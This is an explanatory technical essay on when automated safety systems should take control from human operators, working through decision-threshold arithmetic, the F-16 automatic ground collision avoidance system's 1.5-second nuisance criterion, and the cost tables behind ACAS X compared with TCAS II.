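During takeoff, the pilot should decide whether to stop when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation. This matches the threshold formula, because a slow decision does little harm at low speed, when there is plenty of runway left, but near V1 a second's hesitation can turn a correct decision to stop into an overrun.

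Inagaki calls this shift in control a trading of authority, which is machine-initiated when the computer switches control without the human's approval. The result is a proof about a model, so its reliability depends on how accurate the model's assumptions about hesitation and losses are. The middle range would also be awkward in practice, because a crew needs to know before the engine fails who is in charge.

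The usual message, "engine failure", leaves the pilot to work out what to do, because the right response is to stop before V1 and go after it. Inagaki concludes that conventional warnings do little to reduce these accidents. The analysis favoured showing "go" or "abort" instead, but in Inagaki's experiments with Takae and Moray, the improved display alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

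Other laboratory work that Inagaki reviews gives mixed support for letting the machine take over. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed one of several simultaneous tasks more efficiently when they chose when to switch automation on. Harris and colleagues found that this advantage could disappear when the workload changed abruptly, and that tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. Collision avoidance more closely resembles the conditions Harris and colleagues described. Rouse explained in 1988 that a person with enough spare attention to manage an aid could probably have done the task without it.

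The same approach can compare a warning with an automatic action. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, modelled a car whose computer watches both the road and the driver. If the car ahead brakes hard and the driver is not braking, the computer either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. The chances of preventing the accident are:

with a warning: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds)

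with automatic braking: P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking)

If each detection works 99 percent of the time and 70 percent of drivers respond, a warning prevents 69 percent of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 98 percent. Braking can't do worse in this calculation, because it doesn't depend on the driver responding. But that advantage partly depends on assuming that the brakes, once applied, always prevent the crash (*r* = 1 in the threshold formula). If the road is icy and a driver could have steered around the obstacle, the warning might do better.

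The warning system and the automatic braking system raise false alarms equally often, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, while braking hard on a clear road risks a collision from behind. Observing for longer before judging the danger would reduce false alarms and make automatic braking only slightly less effective, but a later warning has the same drawback as in the F-16.

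The computer can also estimate *h* in real time by monitoring the driver. A driver who is already braking will probably cope, so the computer doesn't intervene, but one who has done nothing with a second left probably won't. An aircraft system could similarly estimate *h* from the pilot's control inputs, which are more informative than an average over all pilots.

Simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe suggest that *k* varies too. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change and could not be overridden, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in those experiments never made a mistake, so drivers could well be less tolerant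 in real traffic.

### Where the calculation strains

Comparing humans with machines requires data for the particular context, and Inagaki quotes a later warning from Sheridan that such data "are mostly unavailable". The missing data matter less when *L* is much larger than *k*. With *L* = 1,000 and *k* = 1, an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real justifies action at any *h* below about 0.97, so the designer only has to be confident that pilots fail more than 3 percent of the time. Precision matters when the human and the machine are almost equally reliable, because raising *h* from 0.95 to 0.97 almost triples the threshold.

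The probability *p* may be just as hard to obtain. Hobbs and colleagues give a rule that triggers a fly-up when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain profile plus a safety buffer. The rule requires no explicit probability, but the size of the buffer reflects the designers' judgement about how likely a crash must be before the system acts. That judgement is easy to overlook.

A single value of *k* hides the spread of outcomes, including rare catastrophes. Suppose 999 false activations in 1,000 do 1 unit of harm each, and the remaining one puts the aircraft in the path of an airliner and does 10,000. The average is about 11 units. With *h* = 0.9, the threshold rises from 1.2 to 12 percent, and the 9 percent alarm no longer justifies acting. Engineers would need to observe about 3,000 false activations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the catastrophic outcome at least once. No test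 programme could run long enough to produce that many, so engineers have to estimate the most important part of *k* by analysing what could go wrong.

An accident that is very unlikely for any one pilot may be almost certain to happen somewhere in the fleet. At one false activation per 1,000 flight hours, the F-16 fleet in the business case would have 192 a year. If one in 1,000 false activations killed the pilot, the chance of at least one such death would be about 17 percent in any year and 93 percent over 14 years.

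The expected-value calculation already includes this repetition and still favours the system, which would save 14 aircraft and kill about three pilots. The air force may still disagree after the first death, because investigators can name the pilot the system killed but not all the pilots it saved. The calculation is also wrong if failures are linked. One faulty software update could cause false activations throughout the fleet on the same day, before anyone could switch the system off.

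**Losses borne by others.** Adding up losses treats them as interchangeable, no matter who suffers them. A fighter pilot who risks a false fly-up also benefits from the system's protection, but a driver who runs into the back of a car that braked for nothing gets no such benefit and never agreed to the risk. A designer could count outsiders' losses more heavily, but has no obvious way to decide how much more, and a large enough benefit to the car's owner would still outweigh them.

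The formula treats *h*, the pilot's chance of recovering unaided, as fixed, but people behave differently once they have the machine. In the example with *h* = 0.9, crashes per real threat fall from 10 percent to 2 percent if the machine acts every time. If pilots relied on it and got into five times as many dangerous situations, that gain would disappear. Their ability to recover unaided might also decline. If *h* fell to 0.5, the formula would lower the threshold from 1.2 to 0.21 percent, so the machine would act on weaker evidence and false activations would become more frequent. A designer who just kept updating the inputs could end up with a system that intervenes more each year as pilots become less able to recover without it.

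False activations might also lead pilots to stop using the system. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. For warnings, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes two reactions: false alarms make people less likely to respond when the alarm sounds, and misses make them less willing to rely on it when it is silent. The choice of threshold therefore affects the human's error rates as well as the machine's.

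*Systems with Human Monitors* analyses an automated monitor paired with a person who, when alerted, checks the evidence and decides. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. The analysis shows that this isn't the best setting for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alerts.

### Other ways to decide

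Sheridan and Parasuraman recognised that expected value is not the only possible criterion, and a different criterion can favour a different arrangement. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated operators and automation dealing with a burst tube in a nuclear reactor's steam generator. Inagaki reports that the work took the least time when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it, but the operators' mental workload was lowest when the computer acted first and informed them afterwards. A designer therefore has to know whether speed or workload matters more before choosing an arrangement.

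Minimax is the usual candidate when nobody trusts the probabilities. It selects the action whose worst result is least bad. For the pilot with *h* = 0.9, the average costs in each situation are:

| | Threat is real | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Machine acts | 20 | 1 |
| Machine leaves it to the pilot | 100 | 0 |

The worst loss from acting is 20 and the worst from holding back is 100, so minimax favours acting. It does so even if the chance of a real threat is one in a billion, which would mean pulling up at every check. If the loss from a false activation is raised to 1,000, minimax rules out acting, even when the threat is almost certain. Minimax regret, which measures how much worse each choice turns out than the best one available, gives the same result in both cases. Neither rule is suitable for deciding when to activate a system, because both ignore the sensor evidence about whether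 a threat is real.

Minimax is more useful when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Suppose engineers agree only that an alarm has between a 0.5 and a 9 percent chance of being real. Acting is worse than holding back by about 0.6 units if the chance is 0.5 percent, but holding back is worse by about 6.3 units if it is 9 percent. A cautious designer would therefore let the machine act, knowing that this choice could be worse by about 0.6 units at most.

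Setting a limit on false activations avoids having to agree on the value of a life. Under this method, known in statistics as the Neyman-Pearson approach, designers fix the highest acceptable false alarm rate and then detect as many real threats as possible within it. The limit still implies a valuation. A regulator who refuses to allow 500 more needless pull-ups to save one more aircraft has implicitly valued the aircraft at less than 500 pull-ups. ACAS X makes its valuations explicit by including penalty weights in its optimisation.

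Auto GCAS puts "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions, which is a stricter rule still. Taken literally, it would rule out every automatic fly-up, since each carries some risk of harm. The rule can work only if designers keep the risk of harm below one limit and interference below another, and then prevent as many collisions as possible within those limits.

Capping the risk to people who did not accept it is more defensible than weighing that risk against other losses. A designer could cap the probability that the system kills an outsider, then choose the design with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the cap. Extra protection for the operator could not then justify exceeding the cap. Someone would still have to choose the cap, and a low enough one would prohibit some systems that save more lives than they take.

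## Choosing the moment of activation: the F-16's ground collision system

Auto GCAS acts when a fly-up started at that instant would only just clear the terrain. The designers had to choose a margin large enough that an error in the terrain map would not put the aircraft into a hillside, but small enough that the system would not interrupt pilots who were about to pull up anyway. For the F-16 they settled on a limit of 1.5 seconds.

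### One cycle of the algorithm

In the calculation Griffin and colleagues describe, the computer first predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a fly-up now, rolling to wings level and pulling 5 g from its present speed and attitude. The version that American and Swedish engineers tested in 1998 allowed for the fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons and the computers' delays, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a journalist's account of a flight in the test aircraft.

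Next the system needs the shape of the ground. The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the height of the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead. Since 1992 the system has used a stored elevation map, which lets it check terrain several miles away in any direction. In straight flight it scans only a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft, and in a turn the fan leans into the turn. In a steep dive it scans an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.

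The algorithm then divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each. In order, these points form a two-dimensional profile of the terrain. This simplifies the comparison but discards the sideways position of each peak, so a pinnacle at the edge of the fan is treated as if it stood directly ahead. The simplification makes activation more likely, and if the fan is too wide, the system could trigger a fly-up when the pilot was passing safely beside the pinnacle.

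Finally, the computer compares the predicted fly-up with the profile. If the two touch, with safety buffers included, it commands the real manoeuvre. An F-16 can therefore point at a mountain for some time without triggering the system, as long as an immediate pull-up would still clear the summit.

The fly-up is violent. In the 1998 aircraft, if the plane was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed the nose away from the ground at minus 1 g. It then rolled at 180 degrees a second and, somewhere past 90 degrees of bank, began to pull, adding about 4 g a second. If the aircraft was too slow to sustain 5 g, the autopilot pulled to the maximum angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Once the flight path pointed above the terrain, the autopilot returned control to the pilot and a recorded voice announced "You got it!"

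Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design because the system holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. An unlatched design would return control as soon as the triggering condition ended, and could then switch on and off repeatedly near the boundary.

A fighter needs only one escape manoeuvre because it climbs so well. Transport and light aircraft climb poorly but turn tightly at their lower speeds, so the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives them at least three: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a common rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and start it just before it too would fail. Having more manoeuvres available lets the system act later, because a pilot who can no longer climb over a ridge may still be able to turn left into a clear valley.

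### Why preventing collisions comes last

Preventing collisions ranks below doing no harm and not interfering, and Griffin and colleagues explain that the higher requirement takes priority when two conflict. If trying to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission, the system goes inactive.

Under "do no harm", Hobbs and colleagues list the conditions that a fly-up must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to interrupt it. Even a perfectly timed fly-up can do damage. During the 1998 flight, the minus 1 g push in one recovery threw a spare data cartridge, larger and heavier than a videotape, through the cover of its case and into the canopy. The pull-up then slammed it onto a panel between the two cockpits. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director for the aircraft, said that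 the roll would bang pilots' heads against the canopy.

The argument for putting "do not interfere" above preventing collisions is that pilots have to accept the system. They can switch Auto GCAS off, as some did with the F-16's older warnings, and it then cannot prevent a crash. Swihart, Barfield and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test*, therefore put avoiding a nuisance above recovering the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that this order "proved critical in acceptance of the system".

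The pilot who told researchers that one false fly-up would lead others to switch the system off was guessing, but interviews are consistent with that guess. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. The pilots did not object to automatic action itself. Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that, when asked for the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with, 65 percent chose a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. These were experimental test pilots at the base that tested Auto GCAS, so they may have been more tolerant than a squadron pilot new to it.

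Simple arithmetic also supports the argument. Suppose the ranking limits Auto GCAS to preventing 98 percent of crashes, and a designer could prevent all of them by letting the system act in doubtful cases. That change would lead to more deaths if the extra interruptions made pilots switch the system off for more than 2 percent of their dangerous flying. If the ranking cut protection to 80 percent, the argument would be weaker, because the ranking would save more lives only if pilots switched the alternative off for more than a fifth of that flying.

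### When the ranking gives up a life

The ranking takes effect mainly through inhibit conditions, in which the system will not start a fly-up even if a crash is imminent. Hobbs and colleagues list aerial refuelling, landing, very low speed, a very high angle of attack and failure of a supporting subsystem. The 1998 version went to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear, opened the refuelling door or selected alternate flaps, and it came back on when the gear went up.

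Suppressing the fly-up in some of these conditions gives up very little protection. At very low speed or a high angle of attack, a hard pull could stall the aircraft, so the fly-up itself might kill the pilot. During refuelling, a sudden 5 g pull next to a tanker would endanger both crews, and the pilot is almost certainly awake because he is holding formation.

The ranking most clearly leads to deaths during landing. Every approach is a descent towards the ground, so an active system would have to distinguish a good approach from a fatal one. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by not acting during landing. Griffin and colleagues claim only that it would have prevented all the F-16's past "gear up" CFIT accidents. A pilot who becomes disoriented on a night approach with the wheels down gets no protection, even if a fly-up would have saved him.

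Subsystem failures are a harder case. Suppose the attitude sensors have failed, so the computer may be wrong about which way is up, and a fly-up is as likely to hit the ground as to clear it. Activating would give an unconscious pilot in a dive an even chance of survival instead of none, but it would expose an alert pilot close to the ground, who would have recovered without help, to an even chance of crashing. If the system cannot distinguish the two, activating saves more lives than it takes only when more than half of the pilots in that position are unconscious. Most pilots whose sensors fail are awake, so the system should generally stand down, although the few who are unconscious then lose their chance of rescue. An exception would be justified if the system could reliably detect unconsciousness.

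### The flight study behind the 1.5 seconds

Engineers need a number to apply the requirement "do not interfere". According to Niedober and colleagues, earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. The Auto GCAS team instead used the time available, meaning the number of seconds left before a recovery would only just clear the ground.

To find out how much time available the pilots would tolerate, the team had them fly towards the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and g loads. Each pilot triggered a recovery on reaching the limit of his or her comfort. In the 1998 aircraft, pilots did this by pulling the gun trigger. The autopilot then flew the manoeuvre, so differences in how well people flew the pull-up had less effect on the results. Swihart and colleagues call this a pilot-activated recovery system. After each run the pilots rated the timing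 of the recovery, their own anxiety, and how precise and aggressive the manoeuvre had been. The anxiety rating showed whether a pilot had accidentally triggered the recovery sooner or later than intended.

Hobbs and colleagues date this study to 1995, while Niedober and colleagues place the flight tests for the nuisance criterion in 1997. Both report that pilots accepted a recovery that was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and timely, beginning no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment that would work. The two conditions depend on each other because a gentle climb has to start early, and a pilot who knows she could have waited and pulled harder will regard it as an interruption.

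The nuisance budget is the 1.5 seconds between the earliest recovery that pilots accept and the last one that clears the ground. Designers have to fit every uncertainty into that interval, including errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted path of the fly-up. If the errors add up to less than 1.5 seconds, the system can include a buffer that covers them without acting too early for pilots.

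The criterion is a limited measure of what pilots will accept in service. The pilots in the study were expecting the dive and thinking only about when to pull. Their judgements also differed enough that the test team had to allow for this when processing the data. Niedober and colleagues argue that the same 1.5 seconds applies to every aircraft, because the aggressive manoeuvre already reflects differences in performance. That is plausible for fighters, but a transport crew may expect far more warning before a hard pull-up.

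### What 1.5 seconds means in height

A simplified dive shows what the budget means in practice. An F-16 with its wings already level is descending over flat ground at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second (about 390 knots), and it pulls up at 5 g.

Let *V* be the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *n* the load in multiples of *g*, and γ the dive angle. At constant speed the dive angle shrinks at a rate of (*g*/*V*)(*n* − cos γ), and the aircraft descends at *V* sin γ. Dividing the descent rate by the turning rate gives the height lost for each small change in angle. Adding up those losses from the starting angle to level flight gives:

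height lost = (*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

Here *V*²/*g* is about 4,080 metres and the logarithm is about 0.071, so the aircraft loses about 290 metres of height in the pull-up. It is descending at 141 metres a second, so 1.5 seconds adds about 210 metres. A fly-up that starts above 500 metres is a nuisance, and one that starts below 290 metres hits the ground.

The dive angle changes these heights enormously:

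| Dive angle at 200 m/s | Height lost in a 5 g pull-up | Descent in 1.5 seconds | Highest acceptable start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 4 m | 26 m | 30 m |
| 15° | 35 m | 78 m | 112 m |
| 30° | 134 m | 150 m | 284 m |
| 45° | 288 m | 212 m | 500 m |
| 60° | 480 m | 260 m | 740 m |

This is why a fixed height makes a poor trigger. A system that always acted at 300 metres would barely save the aircraft in the 45-degree dive and would be too late at 60 degrees. In the 5-degree dive it would act about 17 seconds before it had to.

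The table also shows that, outside landing, the ranking is most likely to lead to a death in a shallow dive, where the errors in the map, the position and the prediction must all fit into 26 metres. Suppose they add up to 40 metres, which is 2.3 seconds of descent. A buffer that covered them would protect the pilot but break the 1.5-second limit, causing nuisance fly-ups whenever pilots flew low. The ranking gives the limit priority, so the system acts too late if the map happens to be wrong by the full amount. Better maps and navigation make it possible to meet both requirements, so accuracy matters as much for avoiding nuisance fly-ups as for safety.

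The formula leaves out several things that the real predictor has to include. Rolling upright from 90 degrees of bank at 180 degrees a second takes half a second, during which an aircraft in the 45-degree dive loses about 70 metres. It loses roughly another 70 while the pull builds up at 4 g a second. The predictor can calculate both losses, so they make the fly-up start higher without using up the nuisance budget. The formula also assumes a constant speed, although an aircraft can accelerate in a dive and slow down in the pull-up. The height lost rises with the square of the speed. For the Arizona dive, at 650 knots and 55 degrees, the formula gives about 1,150 metres, four times as much as in the example. Finally, the ground is rarely flat, and a rising slope ahead leaves less room.

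### What the system gains by waiting

Most pilots who dive at the ground intend to pull up, so the longer a dive continues without a pull-up, the more likely it is that something is wrong. Suppose 10,001 pilots fly the 45-degree dive in the example and exactly one is unconscious. The numbers of alert pilots still diving at each moment are assumptions chosen to show the pattern.

| Time available | Height | Room for error | Alert pilots still diving | Chance that a pilot still diving is unconscious |
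|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 710 m | 420 m | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 1.5 seconds | 500 m | 210 m | 10 | 9% |
| 0.5 seconds | 360 m | 70 m | 0.1 on average | 91% |

If the system waits until half a second is left instead of 3 seconds, an emergency goes from very unlikely to probable, but the room for error shrinks to a sixth. At that point, a 100-metre error would kill the pilot, though the system would almost never annoy anyone. Waiting does not make the fly-up much easier to predict, because the pull-up from a 45-degree dive still takes about four seconds, and Hobbs and colleagues note that such forecasts become more sensitive to noise the longer they run.

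Expected cost alone would favour acting earlier than the designers chose. With the earlier costs of 1,000 units for a crash and 1 for a needless pull-up, acting is worthwhile once the chance that the pilot is unconscious passes about 0.1 percent, which in this example happens when some 980 alert pilots are still diving. Waiting until only ten remain makes sense if each needless pull-up costs about 98 units, or nearly a tenth of an aircraft. That is far too much for a spoiled practice run, but it is more plausible if needless pull-ups also lead pilots to switch the system off, because the cost then includes the crashes it will no longer prevent. Much of the case for such a late activation therefore depends on how pilots react to needless pull-ups.

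### Normal and minimum protection

F-16 pilots can choose the buffer setting because one buffer does not suit every kind of flying. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "norm" setting with buffers adequate for most flying and a "min" setting with smaller buffers for low-level flight. The minimum setting gives less protection but interrupts pilots less often.

The 1998 aircraft let the pilot choose the minimum height above the ground that the system would maintain. With the minimum set at 50 feet, the test pilot flew about 200 feet above the desert at up to 560 knots, over power lines and through cuts in the hills, without a nuisance fly-up. With it set at 200 feet, he flew level across a peak and just reached the limit, triggering a brief, gentle fly-up that the test team compared to a speed bump.

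Those floors are 150 feet (about 46 metres) apart. At 560 knots in a 5-degree descent, an aircraft loses that height in 1.8 seconds, which is more than the entire nuisance budget. A buffer that goes unnoticed at medium altitude can therefore make the system intolerable near the ground. Offering two settings lets the pilot decide which error matters more on a particular flight, but relies on the pilot to choose correctly. A pilot who flies a low-level route on the minimum setting, climbs to practise air combat and forgets to change back will have less protection if he passes out.

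### A design without trajectory prediction

Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, propose a way to time the fly-up without predicting its path at every step. They argue that trajectory prediction demands so much computing that designers often simplify the model of the aircraft. Their controller checks only the aircraft's current state against a rule. If *b* is the height above a buffer zone over the terrain, the rule is:

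*b̈* + *k*₂*ḃ* + *k*₁*b* ≥ 0

Here *ḃ* is the rate at which that height is changing, *b̈* is the vertical acceleration, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive numbers the designers choose. In a dive, *ḃ* is negative and *b* is shrinking, so the sum falls towards zero. Once it reaches zero, only upward acceleration can keep the rule satisfied. The controller lets the pilot's pitch command through if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does. A separate rule levels the wings, and another layer keeps the aircraft from stalling or exceeding its g limit.

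In a steady descent the controller first intervenes when the aircraft is *k*₂/*k*₁ seconds from the buffer. No single value suits every dive, because steep, fast dives take longer to recover from. Altunkaya and Özkol therefore calculated the best values in advance for a grid of speeds, pitch angles and bank angles. They looked for recoveries that used a strong, sustained pull and reached their lowest point at the top of the buffer, which they set at 100 metres.

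They then simulated 850 dives from random starting conditions, and the aircraft avoided the ground in 849 of them. The one failed dive began at 1,121 metres, almost 65 degrees nose down, at 330 metres a second and with 97 degrees of bank. By the formula used earlier, a perfect 9 g pull-up would have needed about 770 metres, and rolling upright and building up the pull probably used the remaining height. The F-16's standard 5 g pull-up would have needed about 1,490 metres, so it would have failed too. In flight, a working system would have acted before the aircraft reached that state.

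The claim that the design is nuisance-free needs more support. All 850 runs started in a dive towards flat ground, so they could not show how often the controller would interrupt harmless flying. Altunkaya and Özkol judged nuisance by how closely the controller's commands matched an ideal recovery and how near the aircraft came to the buffer. No pilots rated the results. In a separate test, a simulated pilot kept pushing towards the ground, and the controller's commands switched rapidly back and forth. Altunkaya and Özkol argue that avoiding nuisance is not a reasonable goal in that situation.

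The fixed buffer also brings back the problem that the 1.5-second criterion solved, because the time available in a given distance depends on the angle of the dive. At 200 metres a second, 100 metres corresponds to 0.7 seconds in a 45-degree dive, well under the 1.5 seconds that the F-16 pilots accepted, but to 2.9 seconds in a 10-degree dive, almost twice that limit. A buffer that varied with the rate of descent would fix this.

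Mountains may be a greater difficulty, because a controller that needs only the aircraft's current state must still detect them early enough to climb over them. Altunkaya and Özkol tested the controller over smooth, artificial hills, using a fixed rectangular scan that reached 750 metres ahead. They acknowledge that it still needs testing over real terrain. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second covers 750 metres in less than four seconds, while the F-16's system examines terrain several miles away.

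## Putting the costs into the algorithm: airborne collision avoidance

The designers of ACAS X had to assign numerical penalties to a near mid-air collision, an alert and each change of advice. Those penalties determine when the system alerts and what it recommends. The designers of Auto GCAS, by contrast, never had to say how many needless fly-ups they would accept to save one aircraft.

### How TCAS II decides

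TCAS II, the version of TCAS that airliners carry, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to closest approach. Two jets 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, for example, have 24 seconds. TCAS II also extends both flight paths in straight lines to predict how far apart the aircraft will pass. If the time and the miss distance both fall below preset thresholds, which change in steps with altitude, it issues an advisory.

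Katz and colleagues describe how TCAS picks a resolution advisory. It projects a standard climb and descent, each beginning after a five-second pilot delay, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then compares the advisories available in that direction, such as "do not climb" or a descent at 1,500 feet a minute, and selects the mildest that provides the required separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that the aircraft don't both climb.

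Fixed thresholds can trigger advisories during normal operations. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) plots the case of two aircraft in level flight meeting head-on at around 8,000 feet. About 26 seconds before they pass, TCAS II tells the pilot to climb or descend if the vertical gap is under 350 feet, and to restrict vertical speed if it is between 350 and 600 feet. But in the United States, an aircraft flying on instruments and one flying visually routinely pass 500 feet apart vertically. Such passes account for 51 percent of the advisories recorded around busy U.S. airports, and more than 80 percent of advisories there come during normal operations.

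Straight-line projection has a different weakness in that it considers only one possible future. Engineers kept adding rules to handle pilots who turn, level off or respond late. The rules became so interdependent that Version 7.1, which made only a few changes, took nearly six years to develop and validate.

### States, actions, probabilities and costs

ACAS X replaces most of those rules with a table of numbers. Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) sets out an early version.

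A state describes the encounter at one moment by the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time to closest approach, and the advisory in force, including how long the pilot will take to respond to it. Dividing each quantity into steps gives 8.7 million states. The actions are to issue no advisory or to issue one of the climb or descend advisories. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, allowing for random changes in the aircraft's vertical speeds.

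The costs are 1 for a near mid-air collision, 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for reversing an advisory and 0.009 for strengthening one. Each second without an alert reduces the total cost by 0.0001, which favors ending an advisory once the danger has passed.

To find the cheapest action in every state, dynamic programming starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and applies this rule one step at a time:

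*J*<sub>k</sub>(*s*) = min over *a* of [*C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *J*<sub>k−1</sub>(*s′*)]

*J*<sub>k</sub>(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* decisions left. *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that it leads to state *s′*. The sum weights the cost of each possible next state by its probability. The early version's whole table took less than a minute to compute.

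### A two-action example

Suppose a system can only wait or alert, and chooses once every ten seconds, starting 40 seconds before a possible collision. If it waits, there is a 50 percent chance that the other aircraft moves out of the way before the next decision. If it alerts, the pilot manoeuvres and the system makes no further decisions. The manoeuvre always works with 40 seconds left, but fails 0.5 percent of the time with 30 seconds left, 3 percent with 20 and 20 percent with 10. These numbers are invented, but ACAS X uses the same calculation.

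Suppose a near mid-air collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. With 10 seconds left, waiting has an expected cost of 0.5 and alerting costs 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, so alerting is better. With 20 seconds left, waiting has a 50 percent chance of leading to that 10-second state, so it costs half of 0.21, or 0.105, while alerting costs 0.04. With 30 seconds left, waiting costs 0.02 and alerting costs 0.015. With 40 seconds left, waiting costs 0.0075 and alerting costs 0.01, so the system waits, then alerts at 30 seconds if the danger remains.

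When the alert cost rises to 0.1, alerting still costs less than waiting with 10 seconds left (0.30 against 0.50) and with 20 (0.13 against 0.15), but it costs more with 30 (0.105 against 0.065). The alert therefore moves from 30 seconds to 20. The table shows the results for 1,000 encounters that begin on a collision course.

| Cost of an alert | Time left at the alert | Alerts | Near mid-air collisions |
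|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 seconds | 500 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 seconds | 250 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 seconds | 125 | 25 |
| 0.4 | never alerts | 0 | 62.5 |

Delaying an alert avoids some alerts altogether because many conflicts resolve themselves, but it leaves less time to escape the rest. Alerting at 20 seconds instead of 30 avoids 250 alerts and adds five near mid-air collisions, or one for every 50 alerts avoided. The system switches to 20 seconds when the alert cost rises above 0.02, because the alert cost is the maximum number of added near mid-air collisions allowed per alert avoided.

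Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos traced the same trade-off by varying the alert cost in their full model from zero to one. In encounters based on recorded radar data, a cost of 0.01 produced about as many alerts as TCAS II and fewer near mid-air collisions. A cost of 0.1 produced far fewer alerts than TCAS II and also fewer near mid-air collisions.

Optimisation also produced behaviour that the engineers had not programmed. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, the optimised system may delay its advice until it is clearer which aircraft will be higher. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The early version also stopped issuing alerts in the last five seconds before a collision. Its model had every pilot taking exactly five seconds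 to respond, so a later alert would add a penalty of 0.01 and achieve nothing. Once the model allowed for some pilots responding sooner, late alerts became worthwhile.

In flight, ACAS X consults the table once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the costs over the positions the other aircraft might be in, weighted by probability. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for advising a descent, 0.013 for giving no advice and 0.020 for advising a climb, so the early version advised a descent. The aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II first advised a climb, then reversed it, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart.

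### What the simulations found

A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Real collisions are too rare to show a system's effect on them, so engineers simulate millions of encounters and calculate the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 5 percent means one NMAC occurs with the system for every 20 that would occur without it.

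Holland and colleagues compared TCAS II with a 2013 development version of ACAS X. They used an encounter model built from nine months of U.S. radar recordings, and gave both systems the same flight paths, sensor errors and pilot responses. The table gives the results as percentages of the NMACs that would have occurred without a collision avoidance system.

| | TCAS II | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs the system failed to prevent | 1.90% | 0.67% |
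| NMACs the system caused | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Risk ratio, as published | 3.60% | 1.48% |

ACAS X cut the remaining risk by 59 percent. The middle row gives an estimate of the harm done by the system itself, which the business cases for Auto GCAS lacked. Both systems prevent far more NMACs than they cause. For every 10,000 NMACs, TCAS II would leave 190 unresolved and create 162 new ones, in encounters that would have ended safely if the pilots had received no advice. ACAS X would create about 81, more than half of the NMACs that remain with that system.

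A risk ratio also depends on the encounters and equipment in the simulation. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 (a ratio of 12.5 percent) if one aircraft has it, and about 62 (1.6 percent) if both have it and their pilots follow the advice. Comparing two systems tested under identical conditions is more reliable than using either system's ratio alone.

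The test conditions can favour one system too. In an earlier trial of a million head-on encounters, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos counted 3 NMACs with their optimised logic and 169 with TCAS II. But the simulated aircraft moved according to the same model used to optimise the logic's table. When they made the aircraft more or less erratic than in that model, the optimised logic still outperformed TCAS II. The radar-based results are better evidence, because the model behind them wasn't built to match the table.

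To measure alert rates, Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas. They report a 59 percent reduction in alerts in one part of the paper and a 50 percent reduction in another. Alerts that required a climb or descent fell by 28 percent, and alerts in routine passes 500 feet apart fell by 67 percent.

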